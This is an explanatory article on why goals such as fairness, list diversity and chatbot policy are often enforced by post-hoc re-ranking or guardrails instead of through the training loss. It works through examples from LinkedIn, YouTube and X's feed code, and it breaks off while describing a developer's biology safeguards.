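# Why goals such as fairness and diversity are often enforced by re-ranking or guardrails instead of the training loss

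## What a training loss requires and which goals do not fit

Developers of machine learning models usually want more than accuracy. They may want a lender's model to approve men and women at similar rates, a page of recommended videos to cover several subjects, or a chatbot to follow a written policy. A developer can pursue such a goal during training by building it into the loss, the number that training lowers, or afterward through post-processing, which changes a trained model's outputs without changing the model itself. In recommendation systems, post-processing is mostly re-ranking, in which a program reorders or replaces items in a list that the model has already scored. In chatbots, it is a guardrail, a separate component that checks, blocks or rewrites the model's inputs or outputs.

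Many developers train models for accuracy and leave fairness, diversity and policy to a later layer, such as re-ranking or guardrails. Part of the reason is that the standard training procedure requires its objective to have certain properties, and these goals lack some of them. People disagree about how much of the practice this explains.

### One step of training

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model is, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

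Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and predicts $w$ times $x$. One training example has $x = 2$ and a correct answer of 10. If $w$ is 3, the model predicts 6, and the squared-error loss is $(6-10)^2 = 16$. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when $w$ changes slightly. Here it is −16, so a small increase in $w$ lowers the loss. Training moves $w$ a short way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, $w$ rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the prediction becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training then repeats the process with another example.

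Large models repeat this with millions or billions of parameters. The survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) writes the total loss as an average over the $n$ training examples,

$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(w),$$

where $f_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$. One step of mini-batch stochastic gradient descent is then

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{|S_k|}\sum_{i\in S_k}\nabla f_i(w_k).$$

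The set $S_k$ is a small random batch of examples, $\alpha_k$ is the step size and $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$.

The main reason for using a batch is to reduce computation. Computing the full gradient at every step often takes too much computation in modern applications, so practitioners usually follow a mini-batch gradient instead, according to *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (Ghosh, Ng and colleagues, 2026). The 2016 survey also points to redundancy in the data. If a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller set, a full pass takes ten times as much computation as a pass over one copy and yields the same gradient. Real data contain few exact copies but many near-copies. *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee* (Li and Wu, 2026) gives the typical batch size as 32 to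 512 examples.

A small sample of examples can guide training because the loss is an average over the whole training set. Suppose four examples have gradients of −16, −4, 2 and 6, with a mean of −3. The gradient of one example drawn at random may have the wrong sign, but its expected value is exactly −3, so it is an unbiased estimate of the mean. Over many steps, the errors tend to cancel and the model moves in the right direction.

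Three requirements follow from this procedure:

1. **A useful gradient.** When the parameters change slightly, the loss has to change too, and by an amount the program can calculate.
2. **An affordable value.** The program has to evaluate the loss on the model's current outputs at every step, which over a training run can mean millions of evaluations.
3. **A sum over examples.** The loss has to be a sum or average of terms, one for each example, so that a random batch gives an unbiased estimate. An objective of this kind is decomposable.

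### Thresholds and sorting

A bank's model gives each loan applicant a score, and the bank approves everyone above 0.5. If a small change in the model's parameters moves an applicant from 0.42 to 0.43, the bank still refuses. The decision changes only when the score crosses 0.5. Any measure that counts decisions is therefore flat, with a gradient of zero, nearly everywhere.

Sorting has the same effect. Suppose a ranking model scores two items 2.0 and 1.9, and the user wants the one scored 1.9. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of ranking quality, divides each item's relevance by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, adds up the results and scales the total so that the best possible order gets 1. With the wanted item in second place, NDCG is 0.63. Raising that item's score to 1.95 or 1.99 leaves NDCG at 0.63, because the order has not changed. At 2.01 the order flips and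 NDCG jumps to 1. Pobrotyn and Białobrzeski (2021) note in *NeuralNDCG* that measures that depend on sorting have derivatives that are either zero or undefined.

The flatness of NDCG causes trouble even for developers who train on something else and only monitor NDCG. *ScoreStop* (Hines and Hines, 2026) describes ranking models that learn from a smooth stand-in while the developer watches NDCG to decide when to stop. The stand-in may still be improving, but NDCG does not change unless the order of the items does, so the stopping rule can end training too soon.

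A zero gradient alone doesn't explain why fairness and diversity are often kept out of the loss, because accuracy has the same problem. Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, so it changes only when a score crosses the threshold, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* treats optimising it directly as impractical at scale. Instead of moving accuracy into a re-ranker, developers train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function such as the log-loss $\log(1+\exp(-hy))$, where $h$ is the model's score and $y$ is the correct label, 1 or −1. This loss falls steadily as the score moves towards the correct side of the threshold. If fairness is harder to train on than accuracy, there must be another reason.

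### Gaps between groups

Most fairness measures in this literature compare groups of people. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, so a bank that approves 60% of one group should approve 60% of the other. Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome. Both groups should have the same approval rate among people who would repay (equal true positive rates) and among people who would default (equal false positive rates).

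A model can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of 100 in group B. A perfect model approves exactly those who would repay. It satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups. But it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. It would also fail the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, since 40 is only 67% of 60. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) cites this rule as a practical form of demographic parity.

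Developers can write many such goals as rate constraints, which limit the share of a group that receives a given prediction. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, give the example of keeping a classifier's positive rate for men within ten percent of its rate for women. These constraints count decisions, so they have the same threshold problem. Cotter and colleagues also warn that evaluating them on a large dataset can take a lot of computation.

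The fault that accuracy does not share appears when the training program estimates the gap from a batch. Suppose the model selects exactly half of each group, so that the true gap is zero. A batch holds two people from each group. In group A the number selected is 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and group B follows the same odds independently. The batch then shows:

| Difference in number selected | Absolute gap in rates | Probability |
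|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6/16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8/16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/16 |

The average absolute gap is $0.5 \times 8/16 + 1 \times 2/16 = 0.375$, so a perfectly equal model shows an average gap of 37.5 percentage points between the groups. Running more batches does not help, because every batch is biased upward in the same way. Larger batches shrink the bias slowly. With 16 people from each group the average gap is 0.14, and with 256 from each, at the top of Li and Wu's typical range, it is still about 0.035.

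Rychener and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distances between groups, the penalty computed on a finite sample is on average at least as large as the true penalty. It is strictly larger when the two groups have the same distribution of predictions, unless everyone receives the same prediction. They also note that a gap cannot be meaningfully estimated from a single example.

The error also depends on the share of people the model selects, so training cannot ignore it. If the model selects 10% of each group instead of 50%, the true gap is still zero, but the average gap in batches of two people from each group drops from 0.375 to 0.164. Minimising the batch gap therefore favours selecting fewer people from both groups, which does not make their treatment more equal.

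With known group sizes, the signed gap between two groups' rates is a weighted sum over individuals. But minimising it would push it below zero, towards favouring the other group. To hold the gap near zero, a developer has to penalise it in both directions, with an absolute value or a square, and that penalty no longer splits into one term per person. If group A's rate minus group B's is +0.5 in one batch and −0.5 in the next, the signed gaps average to zero, which is correct, but the absolute gaps average to 0.5. Other measures don't split because they are ratios. Precision, for example, is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, and its denominator changes with the model's own decisions. Kumar, Narasimhan and Cotter (2021), in *Implicit Rate-Constrained Optimization of Non-decomposable Objectives*, call a measure non-decomposable when it has no direct expression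 as an average over single data points.

Li and Wu attribute the difficulty to the objective itself. When a loss passes all outputs through a shared operation, such as a sort or a statistic over the dataset, computing the loss on a batch changes that operation. They distinguish the resulting bias from ordinary sampling noise, which averages out. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which presents a method for training fair classifiers, reports that naive mini-batching of a fairness objective fails to converge and can even produce an unfair model.

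Equalized odds is harder to estimate from a batch than demographic parity because it splits the data by outcome as well as by group. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants and 10% of that minority would default, the minority's false positive rate is estimated from only 1% of the data. Nearly three quarters of random batches of 32 would contain no minority applicants who would default.

### Lists as a whole

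Rankings bring in two more measures. One is exposure, the expected attention a group's items receive given their positions in the list. One way to compute it is to give each position a weight that falls with rank, such as $1/\log_2(\text{position}+1)$, and add up the weights for each group. The first four positions then have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. If sellers from group A hold the top two places and sellers from group B the next two, the totals are 1.63 and 0.93. Alternating them, with A first, gives 1.5 and 1.06. Tiny differences in score can produce the larger imbalance, because a seller who misses first place by a hundredth of a point still loses the full difference in attention between first and second place.

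List diversity is a set-level objective, defined on the whole list, that measures how much the items differ from one another. A simple version averages the dissimilarity over all pairs. Suppose two videos have a dissimilarity of 0 if they share a topic and 1 if they don't. Three owl videos then have a diversity of 0, while one video each on owls, chess and cooking has a diversity of 1. Adding another owl video leaves the diversity of the owl list at 0 but raises the diversity of a list of chess videos, so no fixed score for that video can capture its contribution.

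Whether a set-level objective decomposes into per-example terms depends on what counts as one example. A developer who treats each finished list as an example can average diversity over lists without bias. This becomes difficult when the model scores items separately or the lists are too long to process whole. Similarly, NDCG can be averaged over search queries, but it does not decompose over the items within a query, because each item's position depends on every other item's score.

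### Judgements and late outcomes

Some goals have no formula to evaluate. For example, at least initially, a person has to judge whether a chatbot's answer complies with a policy against unlicensed medical advice by reading both.

Ordinary training also relies on human labels, but it can reuse them. The label "cat" on a photograph stays correct as the model's parameters change, so one label serves for the whole run. A verdict on a chatbot's answer applies only to that answer, and after a few thousand more steps the model writes different ones. Judging 32 new answers at each of 100,000 steps would take 3.2 million verdicts. At 30 seconds each, that is almost 27,000 hours, or more than 13 working years for one person. Even then, a verdict of "violates the policy" gives the training program a number but no information about how that number would change if the parameters changed. Policy-gradient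 methods can use the number as a reward without differentiating it, but a person or a program still has to supply it.

Goals are also hard to train on when their outcomes take months to observe. A streaming service may want its subscribers to be glad in six months that they stayed. By then, the service has probably retrained the model many times, and each subscriber has seen thousands of recommendations, any of which might have affected how they feel. So developers train on what they can record immediately, such as clicks or minutes watched.

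Training on a substitute for the true outcome can produce a less accurate rule that excludes a whole group, as a small example from Rychener and colleagues shows. People are split evenly between two groups, and half of each group has a relevant feature. In both groups, 70% of people with the feature succeed, compared with 30% of those without it. The developer has only a recorded label, which is biased. It follows the true pattern in the first group, but in the second it marks 40% of people as successes whether or not they have the feature. The rule that best fits these labels selects nobody from the second group. It is wrong on 35% of recorded labels and 40% of true outcomes. A rule that uses only the feature and ignores the group is wrong on 40% of recorded labels but only 30% of true outcomes. The developer could not see this from the training loss, because the true outcome is not in the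 data.

Goals can often be measured, but only imperfectly. Cotter and colleagues mention developers who have a small set of expert ratings and a large set of noisy ones. These developers can require a minimum accuracy on the expert set while minimising errors on the noisy one.

### Which goal fails which requirement

| Goal | Useful gradient | Affordable value | Sum over examples |
|---|---|---|---|
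| Accuracy | Fails: counts threshold crossings | Meets, once labels exist | Meets |
| Ranking quality (NDCG) | Fails: depends on a sort | Meets, once relevance labels exist | Meets across queries, fails across items in a list |
| Equalized odds | Fails: counts decisions | Meets if group and outcome are on record, though costly on large data | Fails |
| List diversity | Fails where a sort or cut-off picks the list | Meets, given a measure of similarity | Fails across items |
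| Policy compliance | Fails: a verdict on finished text | Fails where people must judge | Meets for rules about single answers |
| Long-term satisfaction | Fails: no known formula | Fails: arrives months later | Meets across users, fails across single recommendations |

A goal can be unsuitable for a training loss because it is not differentiable, not decomposable or not measured, and fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. *Large-scale Stochastic Optimization of NDCG Surrogates for Deep Learning with Provable Convergence* (2022) replaces the sort inside NDCG with a smooth function, which restores the gradient. But a sample still does not readily give an unbiased estimate of that gradient, because each item's smoothed rank depends on all the other items and then passes through a logarithm and a division. Demographic parity is measured by counting approvals, which requires no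 outcome labels. An organisation that records group membership can therefore measure the gap on the day it makes the decisions, but it still cannot train on the gap naively.

A surrogate loss can replace a goal that has no usable gradient, but a goal that does not decompose into an average over examples needs a better gradient estimator. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) makes one family of fairness penalties compatible with stochastic optimisation by adding auxiliary variables that training adjusts alongside the parameters. For any fixed setting of those variables, the penalty is an average over examples, and the paper proves that its algorithm converges even with batches of a single example. Rychener and colleagues correct the bias in batch estimates by comparing pairs of distinct people within a batch. This also reduces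 computation, because one gradient of the same penalty would otherwise take a number of operations that grows with the square of the dataset's size, on the order of a trillion for a million people. Li and Wu instead keep a cache of the model's earlier outputs on the rest of the dataset.

These results show that group fairness can go into a training loss, although it takes more mathematics than accuracy does. Missing measurements are a harder problem, because no estimator can recover an outcome that nobody has observed. The options are to collect the judgements, train a second model to predict them, or use a proxy and accept its errors.

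### The usual pipeline

Large recommendation systems work in stages, mainly because running the best model on every item for every visitor would take too much computation. Retrieval, also called candidate generation, uses a lightweight model to cut a catalogue of perhaps ten million videos to a candidate pool of a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower, more accurate ranking model then scores each candidate, usually one at a time. Re-ranking then adjusts the scored list, and filters remove items that must not appear.

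Google's *Re-ranking*, a guide for developers, treats re-ranking and filtering together as the final stage. A program can drop some candidates or apply a hand-written transformation to the ranker's scores, for instance to account for a video's age or signs of click-bait. The guide also addresses diversity and fairness in other parts of the system. For diversity, it suggests re-ranking by genre or other metadata, but also training several candidate generators on different sources and several rankers with different objectives. For fairness, it recommends comprehensive training data, separate metrics for each demographic group, separate models for underserved groups and a wider range of perspectives in the design team, but does not mention re-ranking.

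Re-ranking at the last stage is appealing because it avoids two of the three requirements of a training loss. A re-ranker works on the finished list, so it can count genres or add up exposure exactly instead of relying on a batch that can be unrepresentative. It runs once per request and needs no gradient. The goal must still be measurable, so a re-ranker cannot reorder a list by satisfaction six months from now unless something predicts that satisfaction today.

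A generative model usually produces a single answer, so there is no list to reorder. Guardrails instead check the model's input, its output or both. An input check examines the user's request before it reaches the model and can refuse or alter it. An output check examines the draft answer before the user sees it and can let it through, block it, rewrite it or have the model generate another. Either check may be a list of forbidden terms, a small classifier or a second language model with the policy text in its instructions. It only has to assess the text it receives, and it doesn't change the generating model's parameters.

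## The case for re-ranking a finished list

Supporters of re-ranking train the model only to predict relevance and leave the mix of topics, sellers or candidates to the re-ranker. They consider re-ranking the right place to handle diversity, rather than a stopgap until someone finds a better loss, because diversity is a property of the whole list. They also point out that the same re-ranker can follow any model, and that its operator can strengthen or weaken it without retraining the model.

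### Matching a person's mix of interests

Harald Steck of Netflix made the first argument in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018). He reasons that if someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, about 70% of their recommendations should be romances and about 30% action films. He calls such a list calibrated.

Training for accuracy tends to crowd out the smaller interest. Suppose a model must predict the genre of the next film from the 70–30 split alone. Always predicting romance is right 70% of the time, while predicting each genre in proportion to its share is right only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. A program that applies the more accurate rule at all ten positions recommends ten romances.

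Calibration, like diversity, depends on the whole list, so Steck works on the list after the model has scored the films. His re-ranker looks for the list $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i\in I}s(i)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_I).$$

Here $s(i)$ is the model's score for film $i$, $p$ is the mix of genres in the person's history and $q_I$ is the mix in the list. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two mixes match and grows steeply when a genre from the history is almost absent from the list. Steck blends a little of $p$ into $q_I$ to keep the divergence finite when a genre is missing. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much calibration counts.

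With a 1% blend, a list of ten romances has a divergence of 1.13. Replacing one romance with an action film lowers it to 0.15, a second replacement lowers it to 0.03, and a third brings it to zero. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and each replacement lowers the total score by 0.1. The first replacement is clearly worthwhile and the second barely so, but the third reduces the divergence too little to justify the lower score. The best list therefore has eight romances and two action films, which is close to the person's history but not an exact match. A higher $\lambda$ would bring in the third action film without changing the film scores.

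### One re-ranker behind many models

LinkedIn used re-ranking to change who appeared near the top of recruiters' search results. When a recruiter searched for, say, software engineers in Chicago, a model ranked the members who matched. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a layer that then reorders the list so that the top has about the same gender mix as all the matching members.

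The layer sets a minimum and a maximum for each group at every depth of the list. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the matching members, the first $k$ places should hold at least $pk$ of its members, rounded down, and at most $pk$, rounded up. The simplest version of the algorithm fills the list from the top. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from that group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

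Suppose 60% of the matching members are men, 40% are women, and the six highest scores all belong to men. The first two places go to men. At the third place, the minimum for women is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, which rounds down to 1, so the highest-scoring woman takes it. The fourth place goes to a man. At the fifth, the minimum for women rises to 2, so the next-highest-scoring woman takes it. The first five places hold three men and two women, and within each group the candidates keep the model's order. With many groups, several minimums can rise at the same place, and the paper gives more elaborate versions of the algorithm for that case.

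Geyik and colleagues give practical reasons for enforcing fairness by re-ranking the model's output. The re-ranking layer doesn't depend on how the model works, so LinkedIn can replace the model or use the layer in another product. Engineers can build it as a separate service and leave the existing components mostly alone. The researchers also found re-ranking easier than removing bias from the data or the training, partly because other features can reveal a person's gender after a developer deletes it, and because features and models keep changing.

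Another reason the paper gives is that products often apply business rules after the model has ranked its candidates, such as removing people who already work at the recruiter's own company. If the program balanced the list first and the rule then removed both women from the top five, the list would no longer be balanced. Balancing the list last avoids this. The paper treats changes to training as complementary to this final layer, which acts as a "fail-safe".

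LinkedIn tested the layer on live traffic. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, while business measures, such as how many messages recruiters sent and candidates accepted, did not change significantly. LinkedIn then deployed the layer to all users of its recruiting product. This is good evidence that a large company can change the composition of its lists with little harm to its business, though messages are an early step in hiring and the test did not show who got the jobs.

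LinkedIn's rule acts on ranked lists. In classification, the counterpart is a separate threshold for each group, which raises its own dispute over accuracy.

### Penalising repetition

Group quotas work when items fall into a few known categories. Similarity is often a matter of degree, as with two news reports that share most of their facts. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a method for this in 1998, in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds a list one item at a time. At each step it picks the item $i$ with the highest value of

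$$\lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(i)\;-\;(1-\lambda)\max_{j\in S}\mathrm{sim}(i,j),$$

where $\mathrm{rel}(i)$ is the item's relevance, $S$ is the set of items already chosen and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the similarity of two items. The penalty depends only on the chosen item that most resembles $i$.

Suppose there are three articles and $\lambda$ is 0.7. Article A has a relevance of 0.9, B has 0.85 and C has 0.6. B is almost a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.95, while C's similarity to A is 0.1. Nothing is in the list yet, so the program compares relevance alone and places A first. The scores for second place are then:

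| Article | Relevance part | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.420 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.39 |

C ranks second even though the model gives B a much higher relevance score. B and C tie when $\lambda$ is about 0.77, and B ranks second when $\lambda$ is higher.

Carbonell and Goldstein thought searchers might want to adjust this setting themselves. They suggested starting with a low value such as 0.3 to survey a subject, then narrowing the query and raising the value to about 0.7. In their pilot study, four of five participants chose the MMR system for a search task, and the fifth preferred a conventional ranking because it grouped similar stories together. Five people are too few to show that most searchers want variety, but the fifth participant's reason shows why a fixed amount of variety might not suit everyone.

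MMR also weakens the claim that one re-ranker can serve any model. The formula subtracts a similarity from a relevance score, so its effect depends on the scale of the relevance scores. For the same three articles with $\lambda$ at 0.8, B has an MMR score of 0.49 and C has 0.46, so B comes second. If a new model ranks the articles in the same order but gives each of them half the old relevance score, B falls to 0.15 and C to 0.22, so C comes second. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to put its scores on the old scale or choose $\lambda$ again. LinkedIn's rule doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores and each candidate's group.

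### Determinantal point processes

MMR compares a candidate with one chosen item at a time, so it can miss repetition spread over several items. Suppose a list already holds a pure thriller and a pure romance. One candidate is a romantic thriller with a similarity of 0.71 to each, and another is a crime documentary with a similarity of 0.71 to the thriller and 0 to the romance. MMR gives both candidates the same penalty, although the documentary adds something new and the romantic thriller combines qualities the list already has.

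A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets of items that takes all the similarities into account together. Alex Kulesza and Ben Taskar set out its use in machine learning in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning* (2012). Each item has a quality $q_i$, and each pair has a similarity $s_{ij}$. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from these numbers. For two items, it is

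$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1q_2s\\ q_1q_2s & q_2^2\end{pmatrix}=q_1^2q_2^2(1-s^2).$$

The factor $q_1^2q_2^2$ grows with the quality of the items. The factor $1-s^2$ is 1 when the items have nothing in common and 0 when they are identical, so a DPP never selects two exact copies. Geometrically, each item is an arrow whose length is its quality, and two items are similar when their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The determinant is the square of the area the two arrows span. With three items, it is the square of a volume.

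With relevance as quality, the set of A and B from the earlier example gets $0.9^2 \times 0.85^2 \times (1-0.95^2) = 0.057$. The set of A and C gets $0.9^2 \times 0.6^2 \times (1-0.1^2) = 0.289$, so it is about five times as likely. In the film example, the romantic thriller's arrow lies in the same plane as the arrows of the thriller and the romance, so the three span no volume and their determinant is zero. The documentary's arrow points out of that plane, and the determinant is 0.5 with every quality set to 1.

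A developer can control the balance between relevance and diversity by raising every quality to a power. C is the better companion for A with a power of 1, but B is better with a power of 4, because its advantage in relevance over C then outweighs its resemblance to A.

Developers usually want a feed to show the best set of items they can find, but they can't search every set because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten items from a pool of 1,000. They instead use greedy selection, which starts with the single best item and repeatedly adds the item that raises the determinant most. Choosing ten items this way takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons.

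Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose A has a quality of 1, while B and C each have 0.95. B and C have nothing in common, but each has a similarity of 0.7 to A. Greedy selection takes A first and ends with a pair whose determinant is 0.46, although B and C together have a determinant of 0.81. This may be acceptable in a feed, since most operators want the most relevant item at the top anyway.

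The method also works on language models, which often repeat themselves when a user asks for several answers. Vieira (2026), in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*, applies a DPP to whole answers. The program draws a pool of candidates from the model and adjusts their weights towards the target quality. It then selects a small set, either at random from the DPP or greedily. Vieira proves that the gap between this procedure and a DPP over all possible answers shrinks in inverse proportion to the pool's size. On school mathematics problems, the method made the answers more varied, while the chance that at least one was correct stayed about the same. A developer can therefore create a finished list where the model doesn't supply one, but has to generate extra candidates to do so.

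### X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show how a very large feed divides the work. It first released the current system's code on January 20, 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Larger releases followed in May and August.

X (2026) says in its May release documentation that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, takes a user's history of likes, replies and other actions as input. For each candidate post, the model then predicts the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on.

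The same documentation shows that X uses the model to predict relevance and written rules for much of the rest. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. After scoring, another rule lowers the scores of repeated authors "to ensure feed diversity". A last set of filters removes deleted posts, spam, violent material and extra branches of the same conversation. These rules are consistent with the claim about hand-made features, which X limits elsewhere in the document to features for predicting relevance.

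The rule about authors has to sit outside the ranker because the ranker scores each post separately. A transformer normally lets every part of its input influence every other part through a mechanism called attention. X blocks attention between candidate posts, so a post's score depends on the user and the post itself but not on the other posts in the batch. codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walkthrough of the January code, describes the same block. If one author has written five promising posts, the ranker can give all five a high score even though they are competing for places in the same feed.

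X says the block keeps scores consistent and lets the system store them for reuse. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 of them are still available, the system can skip both the search for posts and the ranker. A score that depended on the rest of the batch would be much harder to reuse, because it would go out of date whenever the batch changed.

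The rule about authors multiplies each post's score by

$$m(k)=(1-f)\,d^{\,k}+f,$$

where $k$ is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author, $d$ is the decay and $f$ is the floor. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, found this formula in the May code, which did not include X's settings for $d$ and $f$. The August release did. Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, lists a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. No post drops below 25%.

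Suppose one author has posts scoring 10, 9 and 8, and two other authors have posts scoring 6 and 4. Without the rule, the first author takes the top three places. With it, the first author's scores become 10, 5.6 and 3.5, and the other authors' posts move up to second and fourth. A strong enough third post could still outrank them, because the rule lowers scores without limiting how many posts an author can have.

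The rule depends only on who wrote a post, so if five accounts post the same joke, each copy keeps its full score. X has a DPP for this kind of repetition. Bessi reports that in May it was part of an experimental re-ranker that engineers could switch on for some of the traffic. By August, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code applied a DPP to roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 favours the original scores and 0 favours variety. The same source describes the step as optional in one place and as a normal part of the process in another, so it is unclear how many users' feeds it affects.

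X also sets by hand the weights that combine the model's predictions into one score. Bessi counted 22 of them in May. Because these weights are outside the model, X can easily change them without retraining the ranker. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the weight on the probability that a user will mark a post "not interested". That weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, with three values in between.

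An easy adjustment can still be hard to interpret. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29%, but over the same months the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 likes to 79. The weights also depend on the model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that, according to comments in the code, the weights are adjusted for how often each action occurs, so rare actions get larger ones. If a new ranker predicted twice as many replies as the old one, the existing weight on replies would count for twice as much. The rule about repeated authors is less sensitive to such changes, since doubling every score doesn't change the order it produces.

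X's code is good evidence of what one company does but weaker evidence of why, because the published material includes no experiment on the author rule and no comparison with a model trained to produce varied lists. X also sets weights by hand for likes and replies, which are easy to train on. That suggests the company values direct control over its feed for reasons that have little to do with whether a goal can be written into a training loss.

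### The price of variety

Moving away from the model's order always lowers the total relevance that the model predicts. In the MMR example, putting C second instead of B reduces the combined predicted relevance of the first two articles from 1.75 to 1.5, or by 14%. Clicks or satisfaction could fall by less, or even rise, because the model scored B without taking A into account, and someone who has just read A may have little use for a near-copy of it. Only a test with real users can show the effect on clicks or satisfaction.

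YouTube ran such a test on its homepage. In *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) report substantial short-term and long-term increases in user satisfaction from a re-ranker built on a determinantal point process (DPP). On average, users preferred the more varied lists. But the researchers warn that a re-ranker can make recommendations worse when its definition of similarity differs from what users perceive as repetitive. They dealt with this by training the DPP on examples of user preferences. The result supports a separate layer for diversity, but it does not show that a hand-written formula would have done as well.

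Some operators want variety even if it reduces clicks. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that aims to broaden its audience's cultural habits in *Diversified Recommendations of Cultural Activities with Personalized Determinantal Point Processes*. They use a determinantal point process that gives extra weight to each user's preferences, and they judge the balance between relevance and diversity by how people respond online. For such a platform, getting someone to try theatre for the first time may be worth several clicks on another film, but click data can't determine how many.

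*D-RDW* (Li, Heitz et al., 2025) presents a lightweight re-ranking technique for news in which editors set target shares for article properties, such as sentiment or the political parties mentioned. An editor can read such a target and change it the same day. If the same preference were one term among many in a training loss, an engineer would have to change it and retrain the model before the editor could see the effect.

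## The case for guardrails around generative models

Supporters of guardrails want the rules for chatbots and image generators to be as easy to change as an editor's targets for a news feed. They also want a check that runs on every request, whatever the model has learned. OpenAI and Anthropic both use guardrails and also train their models to respond safely. The disagreement is mostly about which rules developers should also enforce outside the model.

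### From score to action

Each check on a model's input or output produces a score, such as an estimated probability that a request breaks the policy. The developer sets a threshold, and the program blocks anything that scores above it, rewrites it or passes it to a different model. Suppose a question about storing bleach scores 0.03 and a question about concentrating a toxin scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the toxin question, while a threshold of 0.02 stops both.

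The classifier that produces the score usually learns from texts labelled as acceptable (0) or forbidden (1). With $s$ as the score and $y$ as the label, the log-loss for one text is

$$-\big[\,y\log s+(1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big].$$

If a forbidden text scores 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and if a small change in the parameters raises the score to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36. The loss therefore has a useful gradient, takes little computation and averages over examples, so it meets all three requirements for training. The labels also stay valid throughout training, unlike verdicts on a chatbot's changing answers. The simplest guardrail tested in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a logistic regression, which is differentiable. Developers therefore can't be keeping the guardrail separate because it lacks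 a gradient.

### A limit at run time

Robots provide the clearest case for a safety limit separate from the model. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss robots that use large pretrained models to perceive, plan and move. They argue against relying on training alone for safety, because it leaves nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors. They accept that training, for instance on human feedback or written principles, improves typical behaviour. But a separate limiter can stop an arm from pressing too hard even when the planning model has made a mistake.

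They also point out that catastrophic failures rarely appear in real-world training data. A loss that averages over examples therefore gives these failures little weight. If one example in a million shows a robot crushing someone's hand, that example gets a millionth of the weight.

The argument is strongest for physical limits, which a program can calculate. As Kim and colleagues note, a physical filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A chatbot's guardrail has to make that kind of judgement about every request. Its operator can guarantee that the check runs, but not that the result is correct.

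### Changing the rules and testing them

Claude Fable 5, a language model Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how a developer can change a guardrail without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful work can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

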